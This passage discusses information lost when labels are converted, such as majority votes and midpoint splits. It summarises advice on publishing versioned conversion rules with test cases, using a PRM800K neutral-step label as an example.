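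The chart can't show the information lost before the mapping began. Individual votes were reduced to the majority vote, and numerical scales were split at the midpoint, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a 2 would become "no" and a 3 "yes". Anyone who wants a different cut-off needs the original files.

*From OA colors to observable access states*, the commentary on the catalogue of scholarly papers, gives the most complete advice on publishing a conversion rule. It recommends a numbered version of the rule that software can run, awkward test cases, notes on every change, and a period when users can see the old and new fields together. It also suggests marking uncertain values as "ambiguous" or "unmapped" instead of choosing a definite value. For PRM800K, a test case might be a solution whose first step restates the problem and is labeled neutral, with "correct" as the expected converted label. If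 someone later changed the rule to count neutral as negative, the test would fail before the new labels reached training data.
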